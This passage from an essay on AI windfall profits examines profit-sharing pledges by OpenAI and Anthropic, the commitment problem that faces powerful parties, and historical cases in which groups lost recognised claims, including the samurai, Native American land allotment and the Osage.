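The money would go to a *distributor*, an organisation that signs the contract with the company and passes the payments on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether it would pay every person equally, help poor countries first or fund charities. They suggest that people might elect some of its managers, or have a right to challenge its decisions in court. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, accepts that taxing windfall profits might be better overall.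 But a pledge needs only the company's agreement, and it can pay people in countries that have no power to tax the company.

### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, which limits how much of its money they can give away. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, allows reasonable donations. Its courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. Payments under the Windfall Clause would exceed 10% of a company's profits once those profits reached about 1.9% of world output.

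O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when directors make it. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost in 2019 at only $649 million. The usual way of discounting, at 10% a year, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still affordable for a large company. They compare the Clause to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion but were probably reasonable pay at the time.

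This argument weakens as large profits become more likely, because at a 50% chance the expected cost would be fifty times as high. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is hard to justify unless investors expect enormous profits. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, so they have more room to sign than most directors do.

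No AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. The hoped-for rewards for signing are goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government will tax or seize the company. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, but a company with no human staff would not benefit from lower wages.

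Companies sometimes keep promises to share. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it did so the next year. The Clause would commit a company to giving far more, at a time when it might need other people's goodwill much less.

### How a pledge can fail without being openly broken

A profit-sharing pledge pays nothing while the company is making a loss. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its profits would have to reach about $300 billion a quarter, thirty times that revenue, to equal 1% of world output. The first small payments would begin when profits reached 0.1% of world output, or $30 billion a quarter.

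OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. If it kept tripling, it would pass 1% of world output in a little over three years, but spending on research and computing could rise just as fast. Much of that spending might be necessary to keep up with competitors, so it would be hard to prove that the company was spending to avoid its pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's stock-market value instead, because managers who pushed the share price down would anger shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

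Profits can also end up in a firm that the pledge doesn't cover. A contract can bind a parent company and add up the earnings of all its subsidiaries, but it may not cover a separate firm with the same owners. If a company sells a successful AI business, the sale price counts as profit and the Clause applies to it. But a company could sell a project early to a buyer who has made no pledge, when success is still unlikely and the price is far below the trigger.

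Competition could keep every company below the trigger even if AI companies as a group became enormously profitable. Ten companies that each earned 1% of world output would together owe 0.09% of it, while a single company that earned the same total would owe 1.8%. If most of the profits went to makers of chips and robots, a software company's pledge would cover little of them.

A company and its distributor could also agree to change the contract, particularly if the company had chosen the distributor's managers. The intended recipients would usually have no *standing*, or legal right to sue, because they did not sign the contract. If the pledge is only a public statement, there may be no contract to enforce. However, a state attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets.

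### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times to about 600 times within a decade.

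In October 2025 OpenAI removed its profit caps. The company now has ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman Bret Taylor (2025) valued this stake at about $130 billion and said the foundation would get more shares if the company's valuation reached a certain level. Microsoft received 27%, according to Fortune (2025).

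Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion (the real total is not public). If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas 26% of the shares would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its shares would bring it only $2.6 trillion. Above about $1.35 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more under the caps. It therefore gave up the most in the case that matters most to non-producers, in which AI companies earn vast sums and few people earn wages.

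OpenAI's main reason for the change was to raise money. Taylor said in an earlier post, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, that it would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Sam Altman had argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the technology, but not when there were many strong competitors. The Japanese investor SoftBank had also made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring. Taylor added that the foundation would have major resources before artificial general intelligence arrived. This is an advantage because a right to profits above a distant cap provides no money until profits exceed it.

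Critics thought the nonprofit had received too little. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi argued that it gave up the right to most of the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion for about a quarter of the shares. He compared OpenAI to a mugger who demands all of someone's money and settles for half.

The nonprofit would have lost more if two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, had not intervened. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings spent more than a year on her review. She examined whether the nonprofit would keep control, whether it was getting a fair deal and whether profit would weaken OpenAI's commitment to safety, according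 to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Under the final agreement, the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a product's release.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit had tried at least once, in November 2023, when its board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. The board took him back within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees used their leverage as workers by threatening to leave.

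The attorneys general won concessions on control and safety but did not preserve the profit cap. They could intervene only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and would have had no comparable power over an ordinary company that abandoned a pledge. The nonprofit held its right to the profits for the public's benefit, but the public had no vote. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the foundation made an initial commitment of $25 billion. That money is for health research and protection against risks from AI, and people who lose jobs to OpenAI's models have no right to any of it.

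### Founders' pledges and Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A fund that paid out 4% of that sum each year could give every American about $13 a year.

Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that its founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropy, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

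The founders would lose little control by keeping the pledge. They jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each founder can give away 98% of their own stock and still have a say in how those votes are cast. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect most of the directors, but its shares carry no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it has no income to pass on.

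Other AI founders have made promises that are no firmer. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and Altman in 2024. Its signatories publicly promise to give away more than half of their wealth, but the promise is not legally binding. The charity Founders Pledge offers a stricter version, in which entrepreneurs sign a contract to donate a percentage of what they earn from selling their shares.

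Anthropic itself has also set shares aside, announcing a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The fund received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If these increases compound, a tenfold rise in value could bring the fund to 15%. Because the additions depend on the company's value, Anthropic could make them without reporting a profit.

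The fund may pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic cites AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not said when payments will start. Nobody outside the company can demand a payment, and the board can decline to add more shares.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Some of the employees' gifts are more secure because employees cannot take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. But the law sets no deadline for paying out the money, and no recipient has a right to it.

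### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust is an attempt to design a fund to receive windfall profits. It grew out of work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, on a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share. In the talk *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova described paying a basic income to the poorest people first and raising the minimum as the fund grew. The designers have been working on the fund's legal form, investments and payouts.

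For now, the Windfall Trust produces research and proposals but does not pay incomes. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an essay it published, argues that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because they would then work harder and invent more. Governments could tax the wealth these systems built up. If AI systems kept their own earnings, a Windfall Clause would not cover that money, because it would not be part of any company's profits.

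### From pledge to property

A company can turn a profit-sharing pledge into property by transferring shares in advance to a trustee it does not control. The trustee then owns part of the company even if profits never reach the level that triggers the pledge. As a shareholder, the trustee could also sue if the founders moved profits to another firm they owned.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe an intermediate step, in which a nonprofit holds bonds that convert into shares if the company earns windfall profits. The nonprofit could go to court to enforce the contract, but its income would still depend on the company earning those profits.

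Much depends on the terms of the transfer:

- The company must have no power to take the shares back or to dismiss the trustee. OpenAI's foundation owns its shares, but the 2025 agreement required only two of its directors to stay off the company's board.
- The trust document should say who receives the income and let them sue, because the law usually leaves the enforcement of charitable trusts to attorneys general.
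- The trustee needs a right to new shares whenever the company issues more, as in Sanders's bill.
- It must also be free to sell some shares each year, because technology companies' dividends are so small.

A stake can be worth having even if it pays much less than the pledge it replaces. If a company earned 2% of world output, a trustee with 5% of the shares would receive at most 0.1% of world output, about half of what the Windfall Clause would pay. Recipients would still prefer the shares if they thought the company was more likely than not to avoid paying under the Clause.

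Companies have reason to prefer the pledge because it costs them almost nothing unless they become extremely profitable, whereas giving away shares costs existing owners something immediately. Directors could not justify giving away 5% of the company on the grounds that it would probably never cost anything. They would need another justification, such as the company's public purpose, and probably a shareholder vote. Anthropic made its fund subject to such a vote. It could make the fund's shares independent of the company by transferring them to an outside trustee, as OpenAI could have done with a stake for the public when it removed the cap.

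## When a stronger party gains by honouring a claim

A trustee outside the company can refuse to return the company's shares, but like any owner it relies on the state to enforce its rights. Every claim depends on somebody strong enough to cancel it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares policies on the assumption that AI systems do not take over, because if they did, they could set people's incomes as they pleased, possibly at zero. A human government that no longer needed its citizens might be able to do the same.

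The *commitment problem* is the difficulty a powerful party has in making a believable promise when it would later gain by breaking it. Suppose a king promises to repay a war loan next year. Once he has the money, he is richer if he keeps it, and nobody can force him to repay. Lenders who foresee this will not lend, so the king's power prevents him from borrowing. Non-producers would be in a weaker position than these lenders because they would have nothing to withhold.

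Strong parties keep many promises to weaker ones. Economists have proposed several explanations, most of which apply only when the weaker party is useful or dangerous.

### Rulers who expect to stay

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily year after year to roving bandits who robbed them and left. He argued that a warlord who stays, or "stationary bandit", collects more in the long run if people have a reason to produce, so the warlord takes only part of their income, stops others from robbing them, and pays for things that make them more productive. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income gains from spending another dollar on public order as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars.

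Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his revenue by discouraging work and investment. Taxing people who produce nothing discourages no work, so he could take their entire dividend or basic income without reducing output. He would still have to leave something for owners who decide how much to invest, but this would protect the people who manage capital, not those who live on its dividends.

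Being useful can also attract exploitation. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little to be worth guarding. People who produce nothing would not be worth enslaving either, but others could still gain by taking their assets.

A ruler's moderation also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay for 40 years can collect 200 from it, while one who expects to stay for ten can collect only 50 and does better by seizing the asset. An autocrat can promise not to seize assets, but Olson points out that no judge can overrule an autocrat who breaks the promise. Olson found no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected property.

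*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, casts doubt on the idea that rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-seeking owners. Both needed their people's labour, yet their policies led to famines that killed millions. A ruler who needs people's labour has a reason to protect them, but he may care more about something else.

### The English Crown's debts

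*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) shows that English kings in the early 17th century did not always repay their loans, even though they needed to borrow again. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

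In the revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, showing that it could remove a king. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the kind of people who had lent the money. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

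Later research has weakened the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, so their eventual fall may have had causes that Britain shared with its neighbours. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less.

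In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) still thinks 1688 changed a great deal, but he emphasises taxes. Parliament had granted James II the customs duties mostly for life. It granted them to William for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to cut off about 7% of royal income under James and 69% under William and Mary, after discounting for the delay before the money would stop. Because Parliament now had this power, it was willing to grant more. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their average for 1665 to 1685.

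In both accounts, the king kept his promises because other people had money he needed. Non-producers could copy the English institutions, but the only money they could withhold would be money their claims had paid them. A public trust that owned much of the economy might do better by financing the government one year at a time, as Parliament did, but only if the government could not seize the trust.

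### The vote as a lasting concession

In the 19th century, rich elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this mainly because they feared revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everybody knows the payments will stop when the threat has passed.

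Suppose the rich pay the poor 10 in years when the poor could revolt and nothing in other years, while a revolution would bring the poor 5 every year. If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments average 9 a year and the poor accept them. If they could revolt in only one year out of ten, the payments average 1 a year, so they revolt when they can. When the threat is rare, the rich therefore have to offer something that lasts. The vote does this because it lets the poor set taxes even in years when they couldn't revolt.

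Earl Grey, Britain's prime minister, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers introduced a welfare state without giving up control of the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think the German case fits their model, because a workers' movement that was always strong could rely on the benefits continuing.

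Other evidence is mixed. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, cites a study by Aidt and Jensen that supports the link between the threat of revolution and the extension of voting rights in Europe. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* examines the local councils that Tsar Alexander II created in Russia. Peasants received less representation in districts with a history of unrest, as the model predicts, but the redistribution that followed did not fit the idea that representation works as a commitment.

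The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, drops this assumption and lets the rich stage a coup. Coups are more likely in very unequal societies, because democracy costs the rich more there. Full automation could bring more inequality than any country has recorded, which would increase both the need for redistribution and the owners' reason to overthrow a government that provided it.

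In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, years when revolt is a threat keep recurring, but people who lost the leverage their labour gave them might never regain it. Even today the opportunity for revolt may be short, because people get used to a lower standard of living. Ova calculates from a model of this process that the opportunity lasts roughly four to nine years. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI models before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax unless it had something to lose by doing so.

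### Property as a visible boundary

In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman explains property without relying on courts or morality. He imagines two neighbours who could rob each other but would both be better off if they stopped fighting. If a stream runs between their farms, they will probably accept it as the boundary. The stream is a *Schelling point* (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an outcome people settle on because it stands out from the alternatives.

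If one neighbour later demands a small tribute, the other may fight even though paying would be cheaper. Once he has paid something, no other amount stands out as a stopping point, so he can expect further demands. Friedman thinks Britain had a similar reason for fighting for the Falkland Islands in 1982, at a cost far above their value.

Friedman's two neighbours are about equally able to attack and defend. Friedman's *A Positive Account of Rights* compares people who defend their rights to animals that defend a territory. An intruder usually retreats unless it is much stronger than the defender. A non-producer facing a state or the owner of an army of robots would be much weaker, so a threat to fight would not be believable. Friedman also points out that some things, such as a person's own body or a hidden gun, are easier for their holder to control than for anyone else. A share in a distant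 data centre lacks this protection.

Defining a claim clearly can still help other people defend it. Alaska's dividend formula did not prevent the governor from making the first cut, but everyone could see the cut because the formula specified the payment due each year. Legislators now choose the amount themselves, so a $1,000 payment is no longer obviously a greater violation than a $1,600 one.

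### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration. Each year a stronger party pays c to the holders of a claim. It gains b from their cooperation, for instance because they work, lend or fight for it, and it values their welfare at a. If it breaks the claim, all three end and it suffers a one-off penalty p. It treats a gain next year as worth d times the same gain now, where d is below 1. It honours the claim if

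p + (b + a − c)/(1 − d) ≥ 0.

Dividing a yearly amount by 1 − d gives its present value over all years, because 1 + d + d² + … equals 1/(1 − d). If d is 0.95, this sum is 20, so paying 1 a year for ever costs the same as paying 20 now. The table starts with a payment of 1 a year.

| Situation | b | a | Value of honouring the claim, before any penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders are useful | 3 | 0 | 40 | none |
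| Holders are neither useful nor valued | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Holders are valued but not useful | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Neither useful nor valued, and the claim grows by 4% a year | 0 | 0 | −83 | 83 |
| Valued at a constant 1, and the claim grows by 4% a year | 0 | 1 | −63 | 63 |

Each payment in the growing claim is 1.04 times the one before and counts 0.95 times as much. Since 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988, the sum is 1/(1 − 0.988), or about 83. Indexing therefore makes a claim more valuable to its holders and more tempting to break. The penalty needed to protect the claim also grows, to at least about 169 after 18 years, when the payment has doubled. The temptation would grow more slowly if the stronger party valued each extra dollar less as it became richer.

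Freezing the growing claim at 1 a year would save the stronger party 63, compared with 83 for cancelling it, and would probably provoke much less resistance.

Goodwill alone is enough for the stronger party to honour the claim when a equals 1, meaning that it values the holders' welfare as much as the money it gives up. But the next ruler or the owner's heir may not feel the same way. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody without goodwill takes over, the claim has about a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years on goodwill alone.

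A long record of payment is also weak evidence that payments will continue. Suppose b starts at 3 and slowly falls as the holders become less useful, while the penalty is 10 and there is no goodwill. The stronger party has no reason to stop paying until b falls below 0.5. The holders could receive every payment on time for decades and then lose the claim, even though the stronger party's character hasn't changed.

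This version of the model leaves out what a ruler can seize at once, such as the bullion in the Tower. If seizure brings an immediate 30 and no penalty, a patient ruler with d at 0.95 still keeps useful holders, because they are worth 40 to him. If a war makes him so desperate for money that d falls to 0.8, they are worth only 10, so he chooses seizure.

### Reputation

A claimant who is neither useful to the stronger party nor valued by it can rely only on the penalty for dishonouring the claim. Workers and soldiers can impose a penalty themselves by striking or rebelling, but non-producers would need other people to impose it for them.

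A government that breaks one promise may find that others no longer trust it. If this raised the cost of its borrowing and trade by 1.5 a year, the penalty would have a present value of 30 when d is 0.95. That is enough to protect a constant payment of 1 a year, but not one that grows by 4% a year.

Reputation gives the stronger party a reason to honour a claim only while it needs partners who think they might be treated the same way. North and Weingast mention that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late 13th century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. He could do without Jewish lenders because he could borrow from the Italians.

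A government that defaulted on its bonds would frighten other lenders, but they might be pleased if it stopped paying a basic income, because it would have more money to repay them. Reputation therefore protects shares and bonds better than it protects benefits. It would protect neither very well in a country whose machines could supply nearly everything it wanted, since that country would need few partners.

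### Courts and rival powers

A court can penalise a government only if officials carry out its judgments. The early Stuart kings dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown. After 1688 a judge could lose his post only through a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament. English courts became more independent because the king depended on Parliament, which wanted independent courts.

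Courts and clear laws also help people see when a promise is being broken. The new laws required Parliament's consent for a standing army. Cox observes that a king who wanted to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early, giving his opponents more time to organise. Such a warning helps only people who can still resist or have allies who can, and automated armies could remove much of that resistance.

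Rival powers can protect a claim when each of them would lose if another took it. Olson thinks democracy arises where no leader can overpower all the others and the groups live too close together to form separate small dictatorships. Each group then accepts a parliament and independent courts to protect itself from the others.

Suppose three powerful groups each own 30% of an economy and small holders own the other 10%. If one group took the small holders' property, it would own 40%, and the other two would have good reason to stop it. But if the three groups divided the property equally, each would own a third and the balance between them would not change. Rivalry between powerful groups therefore protects small holders only while those groups find it hard to agree on how to share what they take.

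Weak groups can also look for a powerful ally. Olson suggests that more groups won the vote in Britain because existing voters profited from dealing with them, and because suppressing them would have been expensive. Non-producers could offer an ally their spending as customers only for as long as somebody paid them.

### Owners who fear that they will be next

Powerful owners may defend a rule that protects everyone's property because they need its protection themselves. *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (Broner, Martin and Ventura) describes a case in which such a rule gets people paid in full even though they cannot punish anyone for not paying.

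Suppose foreigners hold bonds that each promise 100, and the borrowers' government would like to let its citizens default on foreigners but would still enforce debts between citizens. A foreigner who expects a default can then sell the bond to a citizen. If the price were 90, any citizen could buy it and collect 100, so competition pushes the price up to 100. The citizens would be better off as a group if they all refused to buy, but each of them gains by buying at any price below 100.

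This works only if the foreigners can sell freely. Broner and colleagues point out that a government can obstruct the market, for instance with controls on moving money across the border. The government also has to be willing to pay whoever holds the bonds after the sale.

A non-producer who owned ordinary shares could escape in the same way, by selling them to somebody whose property the government respected. Owners of shares that nobody may sell could not do this. The ban on sales that kept Alaska Native corporations out of outsiders' hands would therefore have a serious disadvantage under full automation, because everybody who held such shares might belong to the group without power. Even after a successful sale, the seller would need another safe asset or have to live on the proceeds.

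The precedent protects weak owners best when the strong cannot easily tell weak owners from strong ones. Suppose strong owners hold 80% of all shares and weak owners hold 20%. The strong would oppose a law that cancelled every share, because they would lose all of theirs. But if a law could cancel only the weak owners' shares and divide them among the strong in proportion to their holdings, each strong owner's holding would grow by 25%.

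Modern share registers make it easy to single out shareholders by the size of their holding or type of account. Companies sometimes remove small shareholders by exchanging, say, every 1,000 old shares for one new share and paying cash to anyone who owns fewer than 1,000. The law normally entitles those shareholders to a fair price. If a government allowed a much lower price, large owners would lose almost nothing.

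Paying a benefit to everybody does not protect the weak either, because the strong can still gain by abolishing it. Under a 20% tax that funds an equal payment to everybody, an owner with 100 times the average income pays 20 times the average income in tax and gets back only a fifth of the average income.

Strong owners can also respect each other's property without respecting anybody else's. Friedman describes how 19th-century whaling captains followed rules about who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had brought in. Any two captains gained from the rule, even if nobody else followed it. Whalers never developed a rule to limit the total catch, which would have helped only if nearly everybody obeyed it. Two owners of robot factories could likewise agree to leave each other's factories alone and take what they wanted from small shareholders.

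Owners in the middle have more reason to worry. If the richest tenth took everything from everyone else, the poorer members of that tenth might be the next to lose their property. Without an obvious place to stop, they would have good reason to oppose the first seizure. But a law that cancelled only the shares in a special citizens' scheme would have a clear limit, so owners of ordinary shares might feel safe supporting it.

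## What happened to claim holders who had lost their usefulness or power

In 1876 the Japanese government abolished the stipends of the samurai, hereditary warriors who made up 5% or 6% of the population. Most samurai lived on these stipends, which passed from father to son. Like several other groups in history, they had kept a recognised claim after losing the work or power that had originally secured it.

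### Japan's samurai

Until 1868 a shogun and some 250 to 300 regional lords governed Japan, and they paid samurai stipends to fight for them and run their domains. Men from four southwestern domains then led the overthrow of the shogun in the emperor's name. Their government abolished the domains in 1871, which made it responsible for the stipends. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which allowed it to fill an army with commoners. By 1876 stipends took up about a third of its revenue.

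The government cut samurai stipends in stages. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* reports that the shogun's retainers, who had just been defeated in a civil war, had lost about 82% of their stipends by early 1870. In late 1873 the government decided to tax stipends and offered to buy out the smaller ones, paying six years' income for a hereditary stipend. About 95,000 samurai eventually accepted a buyout, and many quickly spent the money on living costs. In 1875 the government switched stipend payments from rice to cash, partly because rice was becoming more expensive. In August 1876 it ordered that bonds replace all remaining stipends.

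| Yearly stipend | Number of people | Average value of bonds | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 34% to 44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 46% to 74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 88% to 98% |

Earlier cuts had already left the poorest samurai with very little, so even these seemingly favourable terms gave them small incomes. The average bond in the bottom row paid about 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Nakamura estimates that about 95% of recipients could not live on the interest, even at the lowest standard of the time. Including the earlier buyouts, the whole class received about 42% of what its stipends had been worth before the cuts began. Inflation then pushed down the price of the bonds.

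Another 35,304 people received bonds worth ten years' income at 10% interest, so the interest fully replaced their old stipends. People could already buy and sell these stipends, which may explain the better terms. But nearly all of the stipends were in Kagoshima, the home of the samurai most able to rebel. Many of those samurai rebelled in 1877, and a largely conscript army defeated them within eight months.

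Most of the officials who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, and some other samurai agreed with them. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes Abei Iwane, who wrote an angry letter to his governor in 1874 because local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He thought it wrong for samurai to live on taxes that other people had to work to pay.

The former lords benefited more than the samurai from connections to the new rulers. When the lords gave up their domains in 1869, the government let each of them keep a tenth of the domain's revenue as personal income, which was often more than they had previously spent on their households. This gave them large incomes to convert into bonds in 1876. A senior minister, Iwakura Tomomi, helped them found a bank that admitted only nobles and paid dividends of 10% to 12% a year. Fewer than one samurai in ten ever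 owned shares in a national bank.

The debts of the old domains allow a closer comparison, because one government dealt with several groups of creditors within a few years. It repaid about 86% of the foreign loans in cash. It also let the domains pay back farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, since the farmers might otherwise have taken up arms. Japanese moneylenders lost about 80% of the value of their loans. The government cancelled more than half of the domestic debt and exchanged most of the rest for bonds that traded far below face value. Many of the big lenders in Osaka went bankrupt. The domains had already come to depend less on these lenders because they could print paper money.

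### Native American land

In 1887 Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in the United States, much of it under treaties. By 1934 they held 48 million. The government had once needed the tribes as military allies or feared them as enemies. But Congress ended treaty-making with them in 1871, and by 1887 the army had defeated nearly all the tribes that resisted. Settlers and railway companies wanted the land but had little need for the people living on it.

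The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide Native American reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. Supporters of the law said that private property would turn Native Americans into farmers. Officials declared the remaining land "surplus", and tribes gave up or sold about 60 million acres of it, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)* notes that tribes often received less than the land was worth.

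Other losses came after the land had become private property. In 1906 Congress let the interior secretary end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent". The owner then received a *fee patent*, an ordinary title that let them sell the land and let the county tax it. The government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, about 10,000 of them without the owner's consent (McMillen 2025, *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*). Officials described this as freeing Native Americans from government control.

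Owners who were forced to take a patent often lost their land. Someone with little cash income suddenly owed property tax, mortgaged the land to pay it, and then fell behind on the mortgage, and the bank or the county sold the land. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah, who had sold her land to pay taxes and debts, said in 1928, "I took the patent but I didn't want to take it." The Indian Land Tenure Foundation attributes the loss of another 27 million acres to the 1906 act and similar laws.

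Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court largely agreed with them. It held that the original trust had promised freedom from taxation, so the government could not remove that exemption without the owner's consent. The ruling could have helped thousands of people, but the commissioner of Indian affairs, Charles Burke, decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had given up their rights. Most people had done so, and the ruling did not help them.

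Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. This protected the land but had drawbacks for its owners. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots on reservations. Plots that owners could sell freely were 13% more likely to have been developed and had 35% more land under cultivation than plots still in trust.

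### The Osage

The Osage had an income much like the one that universal basic capital would provide. Congress divided the surface of their Oklahoma reservation into private plots in 1906, but Osage negotiators kept the oil and gas beneath it as common property. Each of 2,229 members of the tribe received a *headright*, an equal share of the income. Oil companies did the drilling and did not need the Osage as workers. Payments rose from $221 per person in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923, according to the legal history website Famous Trials.

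The law upheld this claim throughout, and nobody could buy a headright. But the law treated many Osage as unfit to manage money, and local courts appointed white lawyers and businessmen as their guardians. In 1925 a headright paid about $3,350 a quarter. Someone with a guardian received $1,000 of it, and the guardian controlled the rest. Some guardians embezzled money, or lent money to their wards until the debt was large enough to justify taking the wards' property. Prosecutors charged only about two dozen guardians with corruption, and all of them settled out of court, according to Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*.

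A headright could still pass to an heir, and the heir did not have to be Osage. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, was married to a nephew of William Hale, a rich cattleman. Between 1918 and 1923 her mother and all three of her sisters died. A gunman shot one sister, a bomb killed another, and poison probably killed their mother. These deaths brought more headrights to Mollie, whose husband could expect to inherit them. Mollie also fell ill, and she recovered once federal agents had moved her away from her husband.

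The FBI counted 24 murders of Osage people, but the American Bar Association mentions evidence that the true number may be in the hundreds. Police, doctors, prosecutors and judges in the area were often corrupt, and some shared in the profits. The Osage tribal council therefore asked the federal government for help, and agents from outside Oklahoma eventually built the case that sent Hale to prison. In 1925 Congress also required the interior secretary's approval for most Osage to have a guardian, according to the University of Oklahoma College of Law.

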